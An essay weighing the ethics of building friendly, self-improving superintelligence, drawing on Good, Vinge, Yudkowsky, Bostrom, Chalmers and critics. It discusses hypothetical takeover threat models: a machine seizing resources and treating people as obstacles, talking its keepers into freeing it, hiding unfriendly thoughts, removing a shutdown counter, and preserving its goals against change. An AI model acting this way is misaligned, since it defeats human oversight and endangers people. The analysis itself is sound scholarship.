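# The moral case for and against building friendly, self-improving superintelligence

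## What is being argued for, and where the argument began

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, from mathematics to politics. No one has built one. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, programmers and philosophers have argued that humanity should, by making a machine that improves its own intelligence, provided its makers can give it benevolent goals. Critics reply that the attempt is reckless, and some say it would be wrong even if it went well.

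Most of those who took up the argument after 2000 were transhumanists, who think it is good to use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, intellect and well-being. Superintelligence is only one interest of this loose movement, alongside longer healthy life, genetic engineering and the colonisation of space. Transhumanists are not necessarily optimists, and they wrote much of the early literature on existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes outcomes in which people survive but can never again improve their condition, for example under a machine with bad goals that nobody can switch off.

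### How a machine might improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own design, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. For example, an AI system that writes the software for training AI systems might take twelve months to find an improvement that doubles its speed. If each later improvement is no harder to find and doubles the speed again, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the total never passes twenty-four months, however many rounds follow.

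Improvements may well get harder to find. If each generation works *s* times as fast as the one before, and each new improvement is *d* times as hard as the last, then each round lasts *d/s* times as long as the previous one. With *s* = 2 and *d* = 1.5, the rounds still shorten (12 months, 9, 6.75), and the total stays under 48 months however many rounds there are. With *d* = 3, they lengthen (12, 18, 27), and the machine keeps improving without ever taking off. Matter and energy are limited, so no real machine could go through endless rounds, and these sums show the direction of the trend but don't forecast what would happen. Whether a machine takes off depends on whether its gains in ability outpace the growing difficulty of the work, and nobody knows that ratio in advance.

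An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence driven by recursive self-improvement, in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes it as a run to ever-greater levels of intelligence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. A sudden change could also happen without self-improvement, through what Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) call "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short essay they wrote while heading two research institutes in the field. Suppose the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write while computers keep getting cheaper. When someone finally writes it, there will already be enough hardware to run a great many copies, each perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster than a person, and the AIs could soon outnumber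 humans.

Friendly AI is advanced AI whose designers have made its goals benevolent towards humans and other beings that matter morally, and have ensured that the goals stay that way. Keeping them benevolent is a large part of the difficulty in a machine that rewrites itself, because each redesign could change its goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom explain that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and get smarter, because these help with nearly everything. A superintelligence with the sole aim of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, would do better with more computers and more matter to build them from, including matter that people depend on. It would also expect people to object, and would treat them as an obstacle. The Singularity Institute, an early research body on the subject, attributed the danger to AI's indifference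 to people and dismissed resentful robots as science fiction.

The argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some people don't accept this because they expect greater intelligence to bring better morals. The argument also assumes a machine that pursues a single aim without limit, and whether people will build such machines is a separate question.

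### From Good to Bostrom

The argument starts with I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists him among seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer, in 1943. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on early neural networks, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In the same report, he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

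The version usually cited came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He also guessed that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

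Part of this is true by definition, since a machine better than people at everything is better than people at designing machines. But the explosion does not follow from that alone, because designing better machines may get harder faster than the machines get better at design. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he gave no measure of how fast the difficulty or the machines' ability would grow.

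Two of Good's sentences turn his technical argument into a moral one. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that both are often left out when others quote him. In the first, which opens the paper, Good wrote that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. The other is his remark about the last invention, which includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not expect people to work out the means of control for themselves. Barrat reads the opening sentence as a product of its time, when the arms race, pollution and war made it seem that only better thinking could save people, and that machines would have to supply it. In a 1962 chapter, Good expected the machines to give political and economic advice, partly to make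 up for problems they had caused, such as unemployment. Good (1970) went further in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposing that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

Good seems to have changed his mind. In 1998, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award, he wrote a biographical note in the third person that nobody read aloud. Barrat got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good said that he had written his opening sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. This story rests on Barrat's account of an unpublished note, in which Good said only that he "suspects" the word should change. Good did not retract his prediction of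 an intelligence explosion, but he had lost confidence that rival nations could handle one.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, had by then made the idea famous as the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the name because existing models of the world would no longer apply past that point. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between humans and computers, or improved human biology, and he suspected that building on human minds would be easier than starting from nothing. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind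 running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which differs in quality. He gave the example of a dog's mind, which might never reach a single human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years.

Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought physical confinement would fail because a mind a million times faster than its keepers would find some helpful advice to give them that also happened to set it free. Built-in rules would fail too, since rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and competitors would build the stronger one. He thought prohibition was useless for the same reason, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He counted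 human extinction among the possible outcomes and did not think it the most frightening. He still thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, since they start the process, though they might not know which choice is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and researcher, turned the forecast into a programme. His *Singularitarian Principles* (2000) set out the principles of people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to bring it about, and *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) discussed how to design its goals. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), in which the economist Robin Hanson disputed that a single system could pull ahead of the rest of the world so quickly. Nick Bostrom,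 a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject into academic ethics from 2003, with one paper on the ethics of advanced AI and another on what humanity loses by settling space late.

### Three claims that often run together

The claim that superintelligence will come is a prediction. The claims that a friendly superintelligence would be good and that people ought to work to bring it about are moral judgements, the first about an outcome and the second about conduct. No discovery about computers could by itself establish either moral claim.

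Whether anyone has a duty to build a friendly superintelligence depends not only on how good the outcome would be, but also on how likely the builders are to succeed in making it friendly, what would be lost by waiting, and whose lives they would be risking. A person can think a friendly superintelligence would be the best thing that could ever happen and still hold that nobody should try to make one this century. If superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, the duty is not to bring it about but to influence what kind it is, and perhaps who builds it and when.

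The writers above make different claims. In 1965 Good held all three, on the condition that the machine was docile; in 1998 he kept the prediction but no longer urged people to build the machine. Vinge was sure of the prediction, gloomy about the outcome, and asked only for better initial conditions. *Why We Need Friendly AI* argues that machines will probably take over the steering of the future, so their goals had better be good. Although it sounds like a call to build such machines, someone who wished that nobody would ever build one could accept the whole argument. The Singularity Institute declined to predict whether things would go well or badly, arguing that if the outcome were settled, there would be no point in trying to intervene.

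### Why the question is now practical

In 2014 Muehlhauser and Bostrom still had to answer readers who thought the subject too remote to work on. By late 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The scale used, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or higher, and none was rated AL5. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps,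 were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that AI systems may end up judging work done by AI systems. The index measures who does the work, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether each model shortens the time needed to make the next. AI's share of the work can rise with only a modest gain in speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026) describes such a case, in which human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI instantly did the work that had taken 80% of a project's hours, the remaining 20% would still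 take as long as before, so the project would finish only five times as fast.

Anthropic does not claim to have reached recursive self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company places itself in one of the futures it sketched that June, in which efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction. AI already helps develop AI, but people are still needed to complete the process. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly urged a slower pace, while President Trump called the fears about AI a hoax and rejected new rules.

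### The positions

Many transhumanists hold that people should build a Friendly AI because it could end disease, ageing and involuntary death. Those who take the impersonal view, which also counts the good lives of people who might come to exist, tend to put safety before speed because the number of possible future lives is immense. On the person-affecting view, which judges the outcome by what it does to people now alive, a sizeable risk can be worth taking, since all of them will otherwise die. Successionists would find it acceptable or good for machine minds to replace humanity. Advocates of relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop a technology because of what it could do, would not build superintelligence, and some would refuse even a friendly one. Others want to get the cures and the wealth from AI systems that do not redesign themselves. Some supporters argue that someone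 will build superintelligence anyway, so careful people should build it first. Their opponents deny that any company or country may take such a risk for everyone without asking. People who would welcome a friendly machine disagree about whose values it should have and what its makers would owe it.

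## Judging the aim apart from whether it can be achieved

People arguing about superintelligence often switch between whether it should be built and whether it can be. Supporters may answer the objection that endless life would be a curse by describing how fast computers are improving, and answer doubts about that progress by describing the diseases superintelligence would cure. Setting out the case for building it as a list of premises makes it easier to see which premise someone is disputing.

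1. People can build a machine that improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds theirs. (Technical.)
2. They can give it benevolent goals that survive every redesign. (Technical, once someone has decided what benevolence requires.)
3. A world with such a machine would be far better than a world without one. (Moral.)
4. The chance of success is high enough to justify the risk of failure. (Mixed. How high the chance is is a technical matter; how high it needs to be is a moral one.)
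5. Nothing else that people could do with the same effort would be better. (Mixed, for the same reason.)
6. When an attempt meets these conditions, people ought to make it. (Moral.)

Therefore, people ought to build a friendly superintelligence.

Someone who accepts the first five premises can still reject the sixth, for instance because they think nobody has a duty to do the best thing available. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller (2021) counts a problem as ethical only if people do not readily know what the right thing to do is. By that test, whether to accept a 10% risk of killing everyone is an ethical problem, but how to keep a machine's goals stable is an engineering problem, no matter how much depends on it. Müller complains that the press often writes as though people already knew what would be most ethical, which reduces the debate to technical problems about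 how to achieve it.

Premise 3 concerns whether the outcome would be good if success were certain, premise 4 whether it is right to make the attempt when it might fail, and premise 5 whether the attempt is the best use of effort now. A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next.

### What the odds change

Let *a* be the chance that anyone can build superintelligence, and *p* the chance that it is friendly if someone builds it. Suppose we score a world without superintelligence as 0, one with a friendly superintelligence as +100, and one with an unfriendly superintelligence as −400. These scores are arbitrary, and people who disagree about ethics will choose different ones.

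Suppose the machine is finished and someone has to decide whether to switch it on. The expected value of doing so, which is the sum of each outcome's score times its probability, is 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*). The sum leaves out *a* because the machine already exists. It is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. More generally, if success would gain *B* and failure would lose *H*, then *p* has to exceed *H*/(*B* + *H*). This threshold is 50% if failure would lose as much as success would gain, and 99% if it would lose 99 times as much. Bostrom worked out thresholds of this kind in 2026 for people now alive.

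Funding the work is a different choice from switching the machine on, because the money may produce no machine. That outcome scores 0, so the expected value of funding is the expected value of switching on multiplied by *a*, the probability that the work produces a machine.

| Choice | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a finished machine | +50 | −50 |
| Fund the work, with *a* = 0.5 | +25 | −25 |
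| Fund the work, with *a* = 0.01 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose the same money would do +2 of good if spent on vaccines. When *p* is 0.9, funding the machine is better than funding vaccines if *a* is 0.5, but worse if *a* is 0.01. When *p* is 0.7, funding the machine is worse than leaving the money in the bank, whatever *a* is. A sceptic who says that superintelligence will never work has given a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but no reason to think the aim is bad. A supporter cannot excuse a low *p* by calling the project a long shot. Although people can judge the aim without knowing whether superintelligence is feasible, they need some view on whether it can be made friendly before they can judge an attempt to build it.

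The calculation is different for someone who expects others to build the machine anyway and pays only for work on making it friendly. Raising *p* by one percentage point is worth 5*a* on these scores, since the friendly and unfriendly outcomes are 500 points apart. This beats the vaccines when *a* is 0.5 and the gain is 2.5, but not when *a* is 0.01 and the gain is 0.05. The gain is positive at any *p*, so people who would never build the machine themselves can still want to fund safety research. But the research may also encourage builders. If it raises *p* from 0.70 to 0.71 and *a*, the chance of a machine, from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected value falls from −25 to −27.

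All of this treats *a* and *p* as independent, which they probably are not. Chalmers expects that a machine made by copying or enhancing a human brain would start with roughly human values, but that other designs might not. If brain copying turned out to be the route that works, that would change our estimates of both *p* and *a*. Making a machine friendly also takes extra work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine that would stop anyone from building smarter ones until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so a more capable ordinary AI would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready.

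People can also dispute the method. Someone who thinks nobody may gamble with another person's life without permission will not accept +50 as an answer.

### How Chalmers divides the question

Chalmers's 2010 argument has only technical premises. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, resource shortages, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

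Because the argument is set out in numbered steps, sceptics should say which premise they reject. Chalmers wrote in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article that he had wanted them to do this. By his count, seven of the commentators were outright sceptics, and four of those seven never really engaged with the arguments.

Chalmers treats the value of an intelligence explosion as a separate question and does not try to settle it. He distinguishes how good the resulting world would be for a particular person and those they care about from how good it would be from a neutral point of view. Ending disease and poverty would be good, but other effects are harder to assess. People living through a continuing explosion might suffer from constant competition, or find that their intellectual work seemed pointless. "We are uncertain about both facts and values," he writes in the 2010 article.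 He thinks people can still make rough judgements about which outcomes would be better, and so can ask how, if at all, they should design AI to make those outcomes more likely. In the terms used above, he argues that *a* is not small, leaves the scores open and looks for ways to raise *p*.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war matter more than an intelligence explosion, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of people's dependence on the Internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others are more so. If there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands for the Internet and millions for the environment. He added that nobody can tell whether such thinking would help without first doing a good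 deal of it.

This is a good argument for paying a hundred people to think about superintelligence, but not for paying them to build it. Little is lost if the thinking turns out to be useless, while a successful builder could put everyone at risk.

### How an "if" becomes a demand

Chalmers reasons from a possibility to something people should do now. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to this pattern of reasoning in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He argued that a speaker making an "if-and-then" statement first mentions a technology that might be possible, then treats it as inevitable when naming a consequence that needs attention at once.

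Ageing is Nordmann's clearest example. It is fair to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version of this argument, anyone who questions whether research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder, and everyone must support the research however remote its success. In the words Nordmann quotes, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey says only that he sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, and he does not accuse doubters of anything.

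The shortened version in effect sets *a* to 1, so a project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success gets credit as though success were certain. This invalidates the comparison with other causes, but it does not change whether the aim is good.

People can also forget that a claim is conditional when they extrapolate from a trend. Paralysed patients who used brain–computer interfaces to spell out words managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replies that no existing trend leads from steering a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts.

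Nordmann makes a related charge against Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines arriving within fifty years. Nordmann reads this as a leap from uncertainty to even odds, and compares it to creationists' demands for equal treatment. But Bostrom's conclusion does not require even odds, because a 5% chance of something that could kill everyone is reason enough to consider it. Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible", which is harder to defend now. He accepts that a scenario deserves scrutiny when it underlies research that someone is already funding, and by 2026 AI companies were measuring how much of their own research they had automated.

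Nordmann also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource. He argues that time spent on imagined mind–machine links takes time from deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' movement and mood. The press now often makes a similar complaint about AI, that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation, bias and the loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated this complaint as a set of premises and tested them. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had attracted the investment, which then led to more alarm. Nordmann is right that a philosopher's time is limited, but whether the subject as a whole draws effort away from present harms is a factual question, and he offers no measurement.

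One of Nordmann's objections would stand even if success were certain. He doubts that people can intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are, or find a standpoint from which to judge an improved humanity. He thinks nobody can tell, for example, whether the world would be better if more people were like Gandhi. This threatens only part of premise 3, because no one has to imagine a transformed self to see that a child cured of leukaemia is better off. But the more the promised good depends on minds unlike present human ones, the less anyone can say now about how good it would be.

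Nordmann accepts thought experiments. People can learn something about their wishes by asking what they would change about their own bodies and minds, even if they don't believe they will ever have the choice. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, also accepts speculation about future technologies, provided that people are clear about how much they know, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. On that view, it is legitimate to ask whether a friendly superintelligence would be good, but anyone who uses the answer to ask for money must also defend the assumption that it can be built.

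### Doubts about the explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions whether the aim can be achieved. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but sees no good reason to expect it to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude ahead. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, and that such growth usually levels off. For example, a 1960 projection had world population reaching infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

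Good ideas also become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip makers' research fell eighteenfold, so they kept doubling transistor counts at a regular pace only by adding huge amounts of labour and money. Gains in hardware do not produce equal gains in intelligence, either. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but that is no reason to think that machines became 33 million times as intelligent.

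These doubts bear on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He thought his argument might largely depend on this thesis, and was disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. Anthropic's 2026 figures do not establish whether the thesis is true, because they measure only who does the work.

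Thorstad then considers what people should do differently if they become less confident that an intelligence explosion will happen. Some people who hope for one consider having their brains frozen or scanned, perhaps while they are still alive, so that a future machine can revive them, although either procedure would kill them. The longer they would have to wait for revival, the worse this plan becomes, because the company storing them may go out of business first. Agreements requiring AI companies to share extreme profits would still be important but less urgent.

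Slower progress would also change the fears, since it would give rivals time to compete with any one machine and give people time to react. A less powerful machine might be unable to destroy humanity. If the danger is distant, later generations may be richer and better informed when they face it. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad argues for concentrating on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

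Much of this lowers *a*, which makes the hoped-for cures and the feared catastrophe less likely in equal proportion and leaves the aim as good or as bad as it was. But some of it affects *p*, because a good outcome is more likely if machines improve slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. Doubt about the explosion therefore weakens both the case for devoting one's life to superintelligence and one of the main reasons for refusing to build powerful AI at all.

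### Why ask before the machine exists

Those who want the ethics done now reply that afterwards will be too late. Müller observes that societies have usually tried to control technologies such as nuclear power, cars and plastics "only once some damage is done". That can work when people are still able to pass a law after the damage, but a superintelligence with bad goals might leave nobody able to try again. Even a milder mistake could last, because the values of early systems may constrain the values of the systems they create, as Chalmers points out.

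This is a reason to start thinking early, but not to start building early, and it doesn't settle how early to start. Thorstad warns that safety methods developed for today's AI may be largely irrelevant to later kinds, just as methods made for the logic-based expert systems of the past might be for today's neural networks. This is a real drawback of starting technical work too soon, but work on the moral questions is less likely to become irrelevant when the technology changes. For example, if it is wrong for a company to impose a one-in-ten chance of death on everyone, it is wrong whichever kind of machine the company uses.

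Whether people think superintelligence should be built may also affect whether anyone builds it. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion are motivational, since people may decide they do not want one or may act to prevent it. He adds that it is not obvious they could prevent it indefinitely. If he is right about the obstacles, a forecast of whether superintelligence will arrive has to include a guess about whether people will think it should be built.

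## The case from ending death and suffering

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, made an early and hopeful case for building superintelligence. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He was working to end death, poverty, child abuse, torture, tyranny and any other evil a reader could name, all at once and permanently. He said he could never promise this, but he wished unhappy people knew that someone was trying.

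He called the best outcome Apotheosis. It would include freedom from pain, but he dismissed an eternity of physical pleasure as sterile. Every human being would keep growing in mind, intelligence and strength of personality without limit, and could become whatever they had dreamed of being. He accepted that this might be impossible, for instance because superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms.

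Under the principle Yudkowsky called Globalism, the outcome also had to be for everyone. He argued that a person who expects the first human mind copied into a computer to win everything, and who wants to be that mind, is not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Selfish motives were acceptable, and people could be "in it for the godhood" if they believed that godhood was open to everyone else. Those who expected the machines to exterminate humanity had to expect to die too.

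Globalism limits what Singularitarians may aim for, but it can't ensure a fair outcome. Yudkowsky also thought equal treatment was likely in practice, because the forces involved would be too powerful for differences between people to affect them, like a tidal wave crossing a pond. But a machine with goals, unlike a wave, can treat people differently if its makers design it to. In 2003, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that the makers might build it to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.

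### Why build a mind before looking for cures

The argument from leverage is that building a superintelligence is worth more than solving any single problem. People solve problems by thinking, so a machine that thinks much better than people could work on all of them at once, and someone who wants to end both cancer and poverty would not have to divide their effort. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve. He expected it to stop ageing, either with microscopic machines that repair the body or by "uploading", which means scanning a brain and running the same mind on a computer. It might also revive people whose bodies had been frozen after death, and help the living increase their own intellectual and emotional abilities.

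MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* concedes that a promise to reach Mars, prove the Riemann hypothesis and cure cancer, ageing and stupidity "just sounds wrong". The essay attributes that reaction to a failure of imagination, and points out that nobody long ago could have guessed what minds would go on to do.

The argument is strongest for problems that persist because nobody knows how to solve them. Ageing is one of these, and a better researcher would help. Tyranny persists partly because tyrants benefit from it, and they would not give up power just because a machine had designed a better constitution. To end tyranny, the machine would need power over them. A plan to end every evil at once would therefore give a machine power over people, and its supporters have to explain why that would be safe.

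Greater intelligence can also produce better weapons, as physicists showed in 1945. Supporters of superintelligence used this as a second argument for building it soon.

### Superintelligence or superweapon

Yudkowsky thought that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. The weapon he had in mind was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. He expected it to lead to a very short war across the whole planet, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also believed that attempts to suppress such technologies would leave them to rogue states and terrorists, and that delay would condemn many people then alive to die of old age. His four grandparents were all still living, and he didn't want them to die.

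Bostrom argued that if superintelligence comes before nanotechnology, people face the danger from superintelligence, but it can then protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people face that danger and, if they survive, the danger from superintelligence as well. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

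Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if it comes before superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 20% chance whenever it comes. Humanity's chance of survival is then 80% if superintelligence comes first and 72% (90% of 80%) if nanotechnology does. But hurrying to build superintelligence first leaves less time for care. If that raises the risk from superintelligence to 30%, the chance of survival falls to 70%, which is worse than if people had waited. In general, if *n* is the risk from nanotechnology and *s* is the risk from unrushed superintelligence, hurrying improves the chance of survival only if the risk from rushed superintelligence is below *s* + *n*(1 − *s*), which is 28% in this example.

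The comparison also assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence, which Bostrom thought likely if it was feasible. If they never built it, they would face only the 10% risk from nanotechnology, and their chance of survival would be 90%.

The case for hurrying depends heavily on how close the other danger is. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an article hostile to Yudkowsky, reports that he once predicted that nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010. The technology did not emerge by then, so anyone who had cut corners on AI to get ahead of it would have taken an extra risk for nothing. The form of the reasoning is still sound, and it could apply to nuclear war or engineered disease instead.

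Deaths from ageing and disease are a more certain harm from delay. They number 150,000 a day, or about 55 million for each year of delay. But an extra 1% chance of killing the six billion people alive in 2000 would have meant 60 million deaths on average, so even this argument supports moving faster only if doing so adds very little danger.

### How friendliness became a condition

Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent machine would be super-ethical, in a way people would recognise as kindness and love. If that were true, it would hardly matter who built the machine or how, and the only mistake would be building it too slowly. When he revised the *Principles* in 2001, he still thought that superintelligence probably brought better ethics, but he no longer claimed to know that those ethics would look like kindness.

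Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as something designers have to build. His short description of friendly behaviour included ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" matters because he expected most moral questions to come down to what each individual wants. On this view, death might be wrong only because the person does not want to die, and nobody should be able to stop someone who chooses it.

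He divided the work into three problems. A machine has to make particular decisions correctly, be able to learn what friendliness is, and want to learn it. He thought the third problem was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and a machine that only obeyed its instructions would carry out the mistaken ones too. A machine that wanted to know what its programmers had intended could ask them and correct the error.

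Yudkowsky wanted the designers to be as pessimistic as bridge engineers who plan for ten times the expected traffic. They should assume that the machine might become superintelligent within hours, that it could hide unfriendly thoughts, and that there would be no second attempt. As a makeshift safeguard, he proposed a counter to track the machine's improvements to itself. After 50,000 improvements without human guidance, the machine would stop improving itself and call the programmers. At 51,000 it would save its work and shut down, and at 51,050 a separate emergency program would shut it down if it was still running. He expected a capable machine to notice the counter and perhaps remove it, so the machine had to understand the reason for the limit and agree with it.

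Yudkowsky was also willing to give the machine enormous power. He imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run all the matter in the solar system the way an operating system runs a computer. Killing or altering someone without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He argued that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, which a machine need not have. This answers only part of the worry, since a machine that didn't value power for its own sake would still have a reason to acquire it if power helped with its other goals.

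The machine's goal therefore matters more than anything else about it, and Bostrom gave a reason to expect that its first goal would last. A machine whose top goal is *X* judges every option by how well it serves *X*. Switching to *Y* would make *X* less likely, so the machine has no reason to switch. The same reasoning would protect a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom limited the argument to machines with a definite top goal, and he thought it was a good reason to build them that way. Today's language models acquire their behaviour through training, not from a top goal written by a designer, so the argument doesn't show that their goals would last.

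Yudkowsky expected that making the AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the work. If so, a careful team would lose little time to a careless one, and early supporters could want both speed and safety. The harder friendliness turns out to be, the more they have to choose between them. The Singularity Institute came to define its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, as stated in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues.

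### The argument by 2014

Muehlhauser and Bostrom set out the mature version, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence is an accident of evolution, and physics allows minds far beyond it.
2. People will probably create such minds. Computers already far outperform them in narrow tasks such as arithmetic.
3. A machine does not have to be conscious to be better than people at steering the future.
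4. The change could be sudden, because of spare computing power or self-improvement.
5. Afterwards, people might be no more able to bargain with the machines than chimpanzees are with people.
6. With almost any final goal, the machines would want resources that people depend on.
7. People will make the first of these machines, so they may be able to give it humane goals.

If they can, they may avert a catastrophe and also use the machine to do enormous good. In 2000 that good was the main reason for the project. Here it comes last, after six steps about the loss of human control, and a reader who does not want to live forever can still accept the argument.

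Like Vinge, Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubt that the machine could be kept confined, even without access to the internet. They add that other teams, perhaps less cautious ones, would be close behind. They recommend confinement only as an extra precaution while a safe machine is being developed. They also think people should start work early because scientists are not good at stopping. They quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, as saying that when people see something "technically sweet" they do it first and argue about it afterwards.

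Step 7 has the least support. The authors say that giving a machine human values is challenging but perhaps possible, and they list open research questions, such as how to extract a consistent set of goals from people's inconsistent behaviour. If nobody can answer these questions, the first six steps become an argument against building the machine.

### Boredom, unfair shares and better uses of the money

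Even if the superintelligence were friendly, a very long life might become tedious. One proposal is that people alter themselves to enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years, as in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, but that would cure the boredom by lowering what they want from life. *Singularity Fun Theory* proposes something better, which is solving complex new problems that break down into smaller ones. A single inexhaustible kind of real fun would meet the objection. But people might still lose interest in an endless supply of problems, just as a chess player can tire of chess long before running out of positions.

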